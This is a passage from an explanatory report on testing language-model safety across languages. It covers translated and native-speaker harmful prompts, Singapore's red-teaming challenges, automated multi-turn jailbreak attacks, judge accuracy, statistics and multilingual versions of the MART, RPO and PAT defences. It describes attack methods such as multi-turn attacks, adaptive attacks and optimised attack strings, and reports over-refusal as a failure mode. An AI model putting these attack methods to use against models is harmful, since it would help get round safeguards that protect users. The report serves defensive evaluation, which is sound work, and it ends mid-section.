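Machine translation is the cheapest way to obtain prompts, and it keeps the requests the same in every language. Singhania and colleagues compared it with human translation on prompts from MultiJail. In Italian, Arabic and Thai, the method made little difference, and the machine translations often drew slightly more unsafe answers. In Bengali, the machine translations drew fewer unsafe answers, by less than five percentage points. The researchers suggest that some subtleties of the language were lost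 in machine translation.

A mistranslation can lower the attack success rate without making the model any safer. For example, if the software translates "pick" as "choose" in a request for help with picking a lock, the model receives a question about which lock to buy and gives shopping advice. The answer is fluent and harmless, so the judge correctly marks it as safe. Excluding incoherent answers corrects for some failures of comprehension, but it would not correct for this mistranslation.

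Let *t* be the share of translations that lose their harmful meaning in this way, and *u* the share of the remaining requests that the model answers harmfully. Then

measured attack success rate = *u* × (1 − *t*)

If the true attack success rate is 30%, and a fifth of the prompts are mistranslated and all of those fail, the measured rate is 24%. If the rate in English is 25%, the other language will look slightly safer than English when it is less safe. Translation errors can also raise the measured rate, because a model may fail to recognise a clumsily worded request as harmful.

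Speakers can find most of these errors by reading the translated prompts without seeing the English and writing down what each one asks for. To save work, they can check a random sample. If a speaker reads 60 randomly chosen prompts and none has lost its meaning, probably fewer than 5% of all the prompts have, so these errors would probably lower the measured rate by no more than a twentieth.

Checking can't correct every fault in machine-translated datasets, which Krasnodębska and colleagues found often contain culturally irrelevant requests as well as grammatical errors and shifts in meaning. Only 30% of the datasets they reviewed clearly include adversarial prompts, so developers testing jailbreak defences will often have to add them.

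### What speakers write when nobody gives them an English prompt

Aakanksha and colleagues paid native speakers to write harmful prompts from scratch for the Aya red-teaming dataset. The dataset has 7,419 prompts in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Russian, Serbian and Filipino, with 782 to 1,009 in each language. The writers also translated each prompt into English and labelled its harm as global or local.

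A global harm is one that people recognise everywhere, such as encouraging suicide. Recognising a local harm requires some knowledge of a place's culture or history. One Filipino prompt, for example, is about denying education to the Badjao, an indigenous people whom the Philippine school system has left out. Someone who didn't know that history might not see how serious the prompt is.

About a third of the prompts concern local harms, but the share ranges from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. These shares depend on what the writers thought of, so they don't measure how common each kind of harm is.

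Because the writers worked separately, the prompts in one language may be more extreme than those in another. The difference in unsafe rates would then be a poor measure of the language gap. Aakanksha and colleagues therefore made a second test set by translating the English prompts into the other languages. This allows a fairer comparison, but 42% of the English prompts were about local harms, and some of those will mean little to a Hindi speaker. A programme needs both translated prompts, to compare languages, and prompts written by native speakers, to find harms that the translated ones miss.

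The dataset also showed why results for global and local harms should be reported separately. Aakanksha and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Aya model in six of the languages, using safety examples of both kinds. Harmful answers fell by 64.3% for global harms and 59.7% for local ones. In French, they fell by 32.1% overall but rose for local harms. A developer who tested only global harms, or reported only the total, would have missed that rise.

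Training on local examples alone worked better than training on both local and global examples. It cut harmful answers by 77.8% for global harms and 71.1% for local ones, so prompts tied to one place may help repair a model more widely. However, GPT-4 judged the answers for these figures, and native speakers who rated a sample found harm about twice as often.

### Singapore's red-teaming challenges

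Singapore has organised two of the largest exercises with native speakers. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (IMDA, 2025) describes the first, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises AI evaluations. Fifty-four specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology met in Singapore in November 2024. They came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December.

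The participants looked for cultural stereotypes in the answers of four models: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23 and SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages. IMDA told them to behave like ordinary users and not to attack the models, so the exercise did not test jailbreaks.

Before the in-person event, the specialists attended online workshops, where each had to bring at least ten examples of bias from their own country. They then voted on which kinds mattered most. Indian participants chose caste as a priority, South Koreans chose physical appearance, and Vietnamese participants chose prejudice against younger people. A translated American list of stereotypes might well have omitted all three.

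During the challenge, participants questioned the models in English and in a regional language, and flagged any answer they considered biased. Annotators then reviewed each flag and accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 from the in-person event and 1,887 of the 3,104 from the online one, about 60% in both cases.

Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the biased answers that annotators accepted from the in-person event, and English for 30.6%. These are shares of the successful attempts, not of all attempts, so they don't show that the models failed more than twice as often in the regional languages. Participants may have tried more or better prompts in their own language, and IMDA acknowledges that participants' language skills affected the result.

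The scoring rules also affected the results. A success earned three points if it took one prompt and one point if it took three, and 86.1% of successes took only one prompt. IMDA chose this scoring because it wanted single prompts for a future benchmark.

The second challenge, in January 2026, had more than 80 testers from 14 countries. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), they tried to extract hidden information from seven simulated AI applications, which were first set up in English and then adapted to a regional language. IMDA had the text machine-translated, and partner institutes in each country checked it. The testers did not help with the translation because they would have seen the puzzles in advance.

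This time IMDA counted attempts, so it could calculate success rates for four types of attack. Two types succeeded more often in the regional languages than in English, by 11 and 31 percentage points, and a third succeeded at almost the same rate in both. The fourth, which relied on social and cultural cues, succeeded less often in the regional languages (26%) than in English (38%). Testers faced the same seven puzzles in both languages, so solving one in the first language could have helped them in the second.

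Vietnamese testers found a weakness that let them finish the easy puzzles within 30 minutes, but the same approach worked much less well on applications in other languages, such as Malay. Testers in one language may therefore be a poor substitute for testers in another, even when both find the models easy to exploit.

### Recruiting, paying and protecting testers

IMDA recruited through universities and other national institutes. For the 2026 challenge, each institute nominated five people who were proficient in English and the regional language, with backgrounds ranging from cybersecurity to sociology. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), the six Japanese participants in 2024 came from two universities, a research centre for language models, Japan's AI Safety Institute and a deep-learning association.

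This is a quick way to find capable people, but most will be highly educated and may not write like other users. IMDA itself warns that a few specialists can't represent all the cultures and languages of a country. A developer should also recruit from different regions, age groups and occupations, and include people who normally write in a dialect.

Language specialists usually need training in how to test a model. In 2024, IMDA gave them examples of suitable and unsuitable prompts, and time to practise on the testing platform. In 2026, testers had a practical lesson on types of attack, tried the attacks on a sample application and learned which methods the rules prohibited. A jailbreak test would need a similar session and instructions to record every attempt, including failed ones.

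Aakanksha and colleagues paid their writers, while the 2026 challenge offered token prizes to the top scorers. Prizes may be enough for a three-day event, but a programme should pay repeat testers for their time. Paying for each successful attack would encourage testers to repeat whatever works and leave out failures, which are needed to calculate a success rate.

The work can also be distressing. Testers may have to read about abuse or suicide for hours, and testing for local harms may require them to write insults aimed at people like themselves. They should know the topics in advance and be able to decline any without losing pay. Short sessions and access to counselling in their own language would also help. In countries where writing about religion or politics can be dangerous, testers may need anonymity and written proof that the work is authorised.

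These protections are harder to provide when few speakers are available. The in-person event in 2024 had one appointed annotator per country for answers in the regional language. If that person had needed to stop, there might have been nobody to take over, so a programme should recruit at least two or three people per language.

### Automated conversations in seven languages

In April 2025, Singhania and colleagues at Amazon published MM-ART (multi-lingual multi-turn automated red teaming), which automates much of this work. A language model reads five human-written harmful prompts on one topic and writes new ones, each of which starts a conversation. After every answer, an attacking model reads the conversation and writes the next message on the same topic.

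The attacking model writes only in English because Singhania and colleagues found that its messages were worse in other languages. Amazon's translation service converts each message into the target language and the answer back into English, and another model judges the translated answer. The table shows the percentage of conversations with at least one unsafe answer, averaged over six target models.

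| Language | After one turn | After five turns |
|---|---|---|
| English | 24 | 41 |
| Spanish | 23 | 45 |
| French | 24 | 48 |
| German | 28 | 53 |
| Arabic | 34 | 59 |
| Hindi | 38 | 66 |
| Japanese | 42 | 71 |

Japanese had the highest rates even though it is a high-resource language. A developer who tested only the languages with the least training text would have missed this.

The paper's headline figure is that conversations in other languages revealed up to 195% more safety failures than single prompts in English. This figure excludes the two smallest models and compares a 21% failure rate after one turn in English with a 62% failure rate after five turns in Japanese, so it combines the effects of language and conversation length.

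Switching from English to Japanese, the worst of the six other languages, raised the rate after one turn from 21% to 34%, an increase of 62%. Going from one turn to five in English raised it from 21% to 36%, an increase of 71%. With both changes, Singhania and colleagues measured a rate of 62%, which is 72% higher than the English rate after five turns. The two effects reinforced each other, since adding the separate increases of 13 and 15 points to the starting rate would give only 49%.

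MM-ART counts a conversation as a failure if any answer so far was unsafe, so the failure rate can't fall as the conversation continues. A rising rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that longer conversations weaken a model's safeguards. Five independent attempts, each with a 21% chance of getting an unsafe answer, would get at least one 69% of the time, whereas only 36% of the English conversations did. To separate the effect of conversation from that of repeated attempts, researchers would have to compare each conversation with five separate prompts on the same topic.

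MM-ART's generated prompts could be as effective as those written by people. The better of its two generation methods led to an unsafe answer in 61.9% of conversations, compared with 60.8% for human-written prompts and 45.4% for MultiJail. Target models immediately refused 49% of the MultiJail prompts but only 12% of the new human-written ones. Singhania and colleagues suspect that developers have already tuned their models on MultiJail or similar prompts, which is a good reason to keep writing new ones.

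However, the 117 human prompts in this comparison were all in English and came from one group of writers. The generated prompts were also in English and were slightly less varied. The results show that software can expand a set of English prompts, but they don't show that it can replace a Hindi or Japanese speaker.

### Which tasks need native speakers?

Software can do most of the repetitive work if speakers supply some of the prompts and check samples of the rest. The table does not cover judging the answers, a task with its own problems.

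| Task | Software | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing many languages | Translates a fixed set of requests and runs the tests | Check a sample of the translations |
| Finding local harms | Produces variations on existing prompts | Decide what to test and write the first prompts |
| Testing other ways of writing | Converts standard text to Latin letters | Write in dialect and mix languages as people really do |
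| Testing long conversations | Writes and translates follow-up messages | Write some of the opening prompts and check samples for lost meaning |

Aakanksha and colleagues have already combined the two in this way. They took 100 prompts by native speakers in each of six languages, half of them about local harms, and had a multilingual model rephrase them. This produced a training set of 5,457 examples. The same method could expand a test set, though speakers would need to check that the new versions kept the intended meaning.

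Native speakers are hardest to replace when the wording of a request makes it difficult to recognise. After the 2026 challenge, IMDA recommended rewriting harmful prompts in each language's own conversational style, including its indirect requests, honorifics and forms of politeness. A translation of a blunt English request is unlikely to include these. If no speaker is available for a language, the developer can still run the automated test, and a high rate of clearly harmful answers would be a useful warning. A low rate would be much less informative, because the model might have misunderstood the questions.

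## How can harmful answers be judged and compared across languages?

After collecting a model's answers, a developer has to decide which ones are harmful. A judge that misses more harm in Bengali than in English will make the model look safer in Bengali than it is. Chance also creates differences in results between languages, and many test sets are small enough for this to matter.

### Three ways to judge an answer

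Native speakers can follow slang, hints and local references, and can tell when an answer makes no sense. But they are slow and expensive, and some are stricter than others. Because different people usually judge each language, a strict Korean annotator and a lenient French one could make a model seem less safe in Korean than in French when its answers are equally harmful. A developer can check for this by having bilingual annotators also label the same set of English answers.

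A judge model can label thousands of answers in their original language at little cost if it is good enough at that language to detect harmful details. However, it may be weakest in the same languages as the model being tested.

The third option is to translate the answers into English first, so the judge can work in its strongest language. But translation can lose the detail that made an answer harmful, or turn a garbled answer into fluent English. *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG* (2026) suggests that translating a request can also weaken the signs of harmful intent, although its experiment can't confirm this.

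Atil and colleagues found in preliminary tests that GPT-4o judged answers more accurately without translation, but they give no figures. The better method may depend on the judge and the language, so a developer should try both methods on answers that native speakers have labelled.

### How well do model judges agree with people?

To check GPT-4o's labels, Atil and colleagues had native speakers label 100 answers per language, drawn from the whole experiment. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.86 in English, 0.82 in Spanish, 0.76 in Chinese and between 0.70 and 0.72 in the other six languages, with Bengali lowest. The team did not check the Swahili labels, including those behind Claude Sonnet 4's highest unsafe rate on HarmBench, because it did not yet have an annotator.

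Atil and colleagues call these figures inter-annotator agreement, but they don't say in the main text whether they mean agreement among the speakers or between the speakers and GPT-4o. Only the second would measure the judge's accuracy. The sample is also small, since 100 answers spread evenly over six models and three types of prompt would give about six per combination.

Other researchers use Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance:

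kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters because most answers in a safety test may be safe. If 16 of 200 answers are harmful, a judge that labels everything safe agrees with people 92% of the time, but its kappa is zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this kind of inflated agreement in its own results. Each judge in that study was fairly consistent with itself, but the judges often disagreed with one another, so running the same judge twice would not have revealed those disagreements.

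In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), kappa between a model judge and native speakers was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi when the judge labelled answers as safe or unsafe. Agreement was lower when it gave graded scores. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri used four labels (safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous) and had 18 bilingual annotators check 3,000 answers. GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.63 across the languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute many of the disagreements to borderline cases, but giving partial credit for near misses raised overall agreement only from 0.64 to 0.67.

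A model judge can agree well with human labels in several languages and still be less accurate in another. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) used three model judges to classify whether a model had agreed to write misinformation. They usually matched human labels more than 85% of the time, but were notably less accurate in Igbo.

Researchers often don't check whether model judges are reliable in the languages they test. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Eight did not compare the judge with human labels or any other reference, and some of the others did so only in English. Only four of the 33 papers judged safety or toxicity, and three of those made no such comparison.

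### What the international joint tests found

An international network of government AI institutes has compared model judges with human annotators in two multilingual exercises. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first, which Singapore's institute led. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. A third model judged the answers, and annotators from the institutes checked its verdicts.

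Annotators labelled 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably.

The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, they disagreed on no more than 5%. Japanese had the highest rate even though it is a high-resource language, while Swahili had one of the lowest. However, the tests differed between languages, and the Cantonese one left out jailbreaks, the category that caused the most disagreement in the non-English languages that included it.

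Most often, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. In one French test, a model revealed a secret password by saying what the password was not, and the judge decided the secret was safe. In Farsi, the judge recognised refusals only at the start of an answer, but the models often explained themselves first and refused later, which may be more polite. The judge also rejected a Farsi story about a man with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but accepted an English version in which he had a Western name.

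Human labels had problems too. The Cantonese prompts were written for Hong Kong, but the annotator applied Canadian law. As a result, one prompt about copying a T. S. Eliot poem no longer tested copyright infringement, because his copyright had expired in Canada. Most languages had few annotators and little cross-checking, and the main results came from a single run.

The most recent published exercise tested agents, which are models that can use tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in each of nine languages. The exercise added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. One model judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI)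 gives averages of about 23% and 28%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

Some disagreements concerned partial harm. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, the annotators counted it as a failure, but some judges passed it. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin, so no single adjustment would work for every language. The rates are higher than in the earlier exercise, but the tasks, models and judges were different. After feedback from the earlier round, the organisers had also moved the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing the annotators. If the verdicts had swayed annotators before, the earlier exercise would have understated the disagreement.

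In July 2026 the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), issued its first guidance on good practice. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking model judges against human judgements on a representative sample. It does not cover red-teaming.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

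A disagreement rate combines missed harm and false alarms, which distort the measured rate in opposite directions. To correct the result, a developer needs the judge's sensitivity (another name for recall, the share of harmful answers that it catches) and its specificity (the share of safe answers that it labels safe). Then

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

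The first part counts the harmful answers that the judge catches, and the second counts the safe ones that it flags by mistake. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen proposed this estimator in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a condition is when the test for it makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. In this invented example, the judge flags 10% of answers in each language.

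| Invented example | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful answers caught | 95% | 70% |
| Safe answers recognised | 98% | 98% |
| Corrected rate | 8.6% | 11.8% |

The uncorrected results show no language gap, but the true rate is more than a third higher in Bengali than in English. A developer who measured the judge's error rates only in English and applied them to both languages would estimate 8.6% for Bengali too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for different models can bias comparisons between them, and the same reasoning applies to languages.

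The same applies when comparing a model with and without a defence. If the defence makes the model add warnings to harmful answers, and the judge tends to rate answers with warnings as harmless, the measured rate of harmful answers will fall even though the answers are just as harmful. Speakers of each language should therefore label some answers produced with the defence and some produced without it.

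The correction's accuracy depends on the labelled sample. If speakers label 100 Bengali answers and 10 are harmful, the judge's sensitivity is estimated from only those 10. If the judge catches seven of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Even if the specificity is known exactly, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from about 9% to 24%.

NAAIMES suggests another method, prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the developer takes the share of all answers that the judge flags as harmful and adds the average difference between human and judge labels in a random sample. If the judge flags 10% of all answers, and people find two more harmful answers per 100 in the sample than the judge does, the estimate is 12%. This avoids estimating the judge's sensitivity separately, but a small sample still gives an uncertain result.

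Neither method works well when harmful answers are very rare. A judge with 98% specificity would flag about 2% of answers from a perfectly safe model, and the formula turns any observed rate below 2% into a negative number. When harmful answers are this rare, people should read every flagged answer and check a sample of the rest for missed harm.

### How many prompts does a comparison need?

Even with a perfect judge, a difference between languages can be due to chance. On HarmBench, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 8 of 200 standard queries in English (4%) and 16 of 200 in Bengali (8%). If the two sets were unrelated, a standard test would give a p-value of about 0.09, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 9% of the time if the true rates were equal. Researchers usually call a difference significant only when the p-value is below 0.05.

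The 95% confidence interval for the language gap runs from about −0.6 to 8.6 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no gap and with one twice as large as the gap observed. The result is therefore not evidence that the two languages are equally safe. A developer who had decided in advance to accept a gap of at most 3 points could not conclude that the model had met that limit.

Before a test, the developer can calculate how many prompts it needs. For true rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the approximate number per language is

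*n* = 7.85 × ( *p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*) ) ÷ ( *p₁* − *p₂* )²

The constant 7.85 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of finding a significant difference if the true rates are *p₁* and *p₂*. The formula gives the following numbers for an English rate of 4%.

| Rate in the other language | Prompts needed per language |
|---|---|
| 16% | about 95 |
| 8% | about 550 |
| 6% | about 1,860 |
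| 5% | about 6,700 |

With only 200 prompts per language, a test would detect a true difference between rates of 4% and 8% about 39% of the time. The joint exercise on agents had 156 tasks per language, and Seah and colleagues acknowledge that this made it hard to reach statistically significant findings.

Running the same 200 prompts five times helps measure how much a model's answers vary, but it isn't equivalent to running 1,000 different prompts, because answers to the same prompt usually resemble each other more than answers to different prompts do.

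### Comparing the same request in two languages

When the Bengali prompts are translations of the English ones, the developer can compare the two answers to each request. McNemar's test leaves out requests that had the same result in both languages, and compares the number that got a harmful answer only in English with the number that got one only in Bengali. If the model is equally safe in both languages, each of these requests is equally likely to be in either group.

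With 8 harmful answers in English and 16 in Bengali, the result depends on how many requests drew harmful answers in both.

| Harmful in both | Only in English | Only in Bengali | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 2 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 8 | 16 | 0.15 |

The same totals can therefore be strong or weak evidence of a language gap. Published rates alone don't show which, so researchers should release the label for every request. A paired test also suits a defence, because the developer can run each request with and without it. Prompts that speakers write independently in each language can't be paired across languages, so comparing them requires the larger samples.

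### Correcting for many comparisons

A developer who compares nine languages with English runs nine tests, and each could show a difference that isn't there. If all ten languages were equally safe and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 37%. The tests aren't fully independent, because they share the English answers, but a false finding still becomes more likely as the developer adds comparisons.

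The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With nine tests, the threshold becomes about 0.0056, so even the p-value of 0.008 in the table would no longer be significant. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 9, the next with 0.05 ÷ 8 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

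Atil and colleagues found the 70B version of Llama 3.1 safer than the 8B version (p = 0.04), but found no significant difference between two Qwen models of different sizes. Correcting for these two comparisons would double the Llama p-value to 0.08.

Their data would allow 162 tests, comparing each of the nine other languages with English for six models and three types of prompt. If there were no real differences, about eight of these tests would still be significant by chance. The developer should choose a few main comparisons before seeing the data and treat the rest as leads for further testing. The developer also needs more prompts, since detecting a difference between 4% and 8% takes about 915 prompts per language with the Bonferroni threshold for nine tests, compared with 550 without it.

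### What belongs in the results table

A single attack success rate can hide several different outcomes. These invented results show the differences that appear when each outcome has its own row, or its own column in a table with more languages.

| Invented example | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests** | **600** | **600** |
| Refusals and other safe answers | 564 | 432 |
| Partly harmful answers | 12 | 36 |
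| Fully harmful answers | 18 | 36 |
| Unusable answers | 6 | 96 |
| **Harmless requests** | **300** | **300** |
| Refused | 9 | 60 |

If only fully harmful answers are counted, the rates are 3% in English and 6% in Bengali, a gap of 3 points. The gap grows to 7 points when partly harmful answers are included, and to about 9 when unusable answers are left out of the denominator. Each method is defensible, so a report should give enough detail for readers to calculate all three.

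Unusable answers should be counted separately because they are neither harmful nor evidence of good safety training. In one French jailbreak test, a model's answer counted as acceptable only because the model had decoded a hidden question incorrectly. Judges also disagree about which answers are unusable. When Zhang and colleagues had two models grade a small Llama model's answers, GPT-4o labelled 94 of the Swahili answers invalid and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 71. Neither found any invalid answers in English. Both judges rated about 42% of all Swahili answers unsafe, but excluding invalid answers raised that share to 59% for GPT-4o and 55% for Claude.

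Partial harm needs a separate label because testers disagree about whether it counts as a failure. Under the guidelines for the first multilingual exercise, an answer that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure was acceptable because it included a warning. The Cantonese annotator followed the rule but questioned it. In the later exercise, even partly carrying out a harmful task counted as a failure.

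Over-refusal also needs its own row. In the agent exercise, an agent could fail a harmless task either by refusing it or by doing something harmful. A pass rate alone doesn't show which happened, and the two failures need opposite fixes. In the invented example, the Bengali model refuses 20% of harmless requests, so training it to refuse more could make it safer but even less useful.

Reports should give the result for the worst language alongside the average. If nine languages have an attack success rate of 3% and the tenth has 33%, the average is 6%, the same as if all ten were at 6%. NAAIMES advises evaluators to consider worst-case statistics when assessing risk.

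Chance has probably also inflated the worst result. If ten languages all had a true rate of 5% and a developer tested each with 200 prompts, the highest measured rate would typically be about 7%. The developer should therefore test the worst language again with new prompts and report both results. The second rate will tend to be lower even if nothing has been fixed, so without this retest the developer could wrongly credit a new defence for the drop.

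## What would a full programme do, from first test to repaired model?

A full programme would find the languages in which a defence fails, repair the model, check the repair and repeat the work for the next version. No known published programme does all of this for jailbreaks in many languages, so the design below is a proposal.

### The test cycle

1. The developer chooses the harms and languages to cover. Before seeing any results, it sets limits on the attack success rate and on over-refusal in each language.
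2. Testers run the model without a defence on standard queries, jailbreaks and harmless requests.
3. They add each defence in turn and run exactly the same prompts.
4. Attackers who know the defence try to get past it.
5. The developer repairs the model or the defence.
6. Testers run every language again on prompts that played no part in the repair.
7. If the model meets the limits, the developer releases it and monitors its behaviour in each language.
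8. The cycle starts again whenever the developer changes the model, its instructions or its filters.

MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, already compares the same requests with and without an attack. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, to eight open models. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one.

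Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may be robust, but Maple and colleagues suggest that they may instead have misunderstood the altered prompts or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. Testers can check for misunderstanding by counting unusable answers, and for blanket refusal by putting harmless requests into the same jailbreak format. If a model refuses those too, the format is triggering the refusal.

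Testers should also run the model with and without the filters that surround it in the finished product. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) recommends this because a failure in the model needs a different repair from a failure in a filter. (The forum is an industry body, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

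When attackers adapt to a defence, they should have the same number of attempts in every language. Otherwise, a language could look safe just because attackers made fewer attempts in it.

### A design with 132,000 answers

Suppose the developer tests 20 languages with 550 harmful requests in each, about the number needed to tell a rate of 4% from one of 8%. Testers combine every request with three families of jailbreak, such as fixed templates, role-play and disguised wording. They repeat the test under four conditions: no defence, MART-style training, RPO and PAT. Standard queries and harmless requests bring the total to 200,000 answers.

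| Type of prompt | Calculation | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 20 languages × 550 requests × 3 families × 4 conditions | 132,000 |
| Standard queries | 20 × 550 × 4 | 44,000 |
| Harmless requests | 20 × 300 × 4 | 24,000 |

The 550 requests are enough only for a few comparisons chosen in advance. Comparing each of the 19 other languages with English would take about 1,040 requests per language after a Bonferroni correction.

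For *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) collected 24,000 answers from five leading models in the 24 official EU languages, at an estimated computing cost of $134.54, or about 0.56 cents per answer. At that price, the 132,000 answers would cost about $740 and all 200,000 about $1,120. Using a judge model might double this, and newer models that reason at length before answering could cost several times more.

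Adaptive attacks need many more answers. Making 50 attempts at each request against each of the three defences would require 1.65 million answers and cost about $9,250. The developer would also have to pay to build the defences. RPO's English search took a few hours on one GPU, and *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* reports training a multilingual jailbreak detector in 29 minutes on two GPUs. MART would probably cost the most, because every round retrains two models.

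Human checking is harder to price, so this estimate starts from hours, using invented assumptions. One speaker spends two minutes on each translated prompt. Two speakers then each spend two minutes per answer on 1,200 answers in each language, 300 from each condition.

| Task | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Checking translations | 19 languages × 850 prompts × 2 minutes | 538 |
| Labelling answers | 20 languages × 1,200 answers × 2 people × 2 minutes | 1,600 |

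At an assumed $30 an hour, the 2,138 hours would cost about $64,000, more than 50 times the price of the answers. Recruitment, training, counselling and writing new prompts would cost extra.

Cost is therefore a weak objection for the largest developers. Kanepajs and colleagues cite an estimate that developing a frontier model cost more than $100 million in 2024. A programme costing ten times as much as the human checking above would still be less than 1% of that sum. The objection is much stronger for a university team or a small company adapting an open model, and a smaller design would suit them better.

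### Screening first, then studying the weakest languages

The developer could begin with the 75 languages that Amazon's translation service supported when Singhania and colleagues used it. It would machine-translate 100 requests into each language and run them in all four conditions, both as standard queries and with each of the three families of jailbreak. This screening would produce 120,000 answers for about $670. It should include the defences because a defence can make a model less safe in a particular language, as DRO did in Greek.

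Such a small sample can reveal only large weaknesses. If 20 of 100 answers are harmful, the true rate could plausibly be from 13% to 29%. Translation errors add to the uncertainty. Kanepajs and colleagues checked 19 supposedly harmful Latvian requests that a model had accepted, and two had become harmless in translation.

The developer would then run the full design in English and six other languages, three with many users and three that did badly in the screening. This second stage needs 730 hours of human work and 70,000 answers, which cost about $390. The staged programme therefore has about the same computing cost as the full design but needs about a third of the human hours. Speakers should also check a few languages that passed the screening, in case bad translations made them look safe.

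The Frontier Model Forum suggests similar tiers, from full coverage of priority languages down to a minimum level of safety for low-resource ones. It recommends wider coverage for jailbreak tests, because attackers can use languages that few ordinary users speak.

### Multilingual versions of MART, RPO and PAT

The developer could use 15 of the 20 languages to build the defences and leave out five, including some low-resource ones, to test whether protection carries over to them. No known study has tested any of the following versions.

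For MART, native speakers would write about 115 seed prompts in each of the 15 languages, for a total close to the 1,700 that Ge and colleagues used for training. If the attacking model writes badly in a language, it could write in English and have its prompts translated, as in Singhania and colleagues' method.

Before the first round, speakers would label a sample of the target model's answers. The developer could then check that harmful answers pass the reward models' thresholds much less often than safe ones. If the two pass rates were similar, the developer would need a better judge, a stricter threshold or human approval of each training answer. Speakers should repeat the check after every round, because the answers change as the model learns.

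**RPO.** The developer would translate the 25 training instructions, add some that native speakers had written, and pair each with a refusal in its own language. The search would then aim to protect the weakest language:

choose *s* to minimise the largest value, over all languages, of: average L_safe( *x\** + *s* ) ÷ number of tokens in the refusal

As before, *s* is the suffix, *x\** is the most effective jailbroken version of a request and L_safe is the loss for a refusal. Dividing by length matters because the same refusal may take many more tokens in Bengali than in English, which would raise its total loss. Searching every language at every step would be slow, but RPO already picks the most effective attack every 50 steps and could pick the weakest language at the same time.

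In this version, a language that the model barely understands might always have the highest loss and dominate the search, so the developer should first exclude languages in which most answers are unusable. The developer would also have to add the suffix to short prompts.

**PAT.** Each language would have its own attack string, and all of them would share one defensive prefix:

attack in each language: choose *a* to minimise L( *d* + *x* + *a*, harmful answer )

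shared defence: choose *d* to minimise the average, over all languages, of: α · L( *d* + *b*, useful answer ) + (1 − α) · L( *d* + *x* + *a*, refusal )

Here *d* is the prefix, *x* a harmful request, *a* the attack string, *b* a harmless question and α the weight given to usefulness. Keeping the original numbers for each of the 15 languages would require 375 harmful requests and 1,500 harmless questions in total. The harmless questions should come from real users of each language, because they protect against over-refusal. A prefix of 15 tokens might be too short to work in all 15 languages, so the developer should try longer ones too.

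Testers should compare both strings with a plain safety reminder in the user's own language. In Mo and colleagues' Bengali test, an English reminder came within one point of PAT on GPT-4. If a translated reminder does equally well, the search isn't worth running.

### Retesting and deciding whether to release

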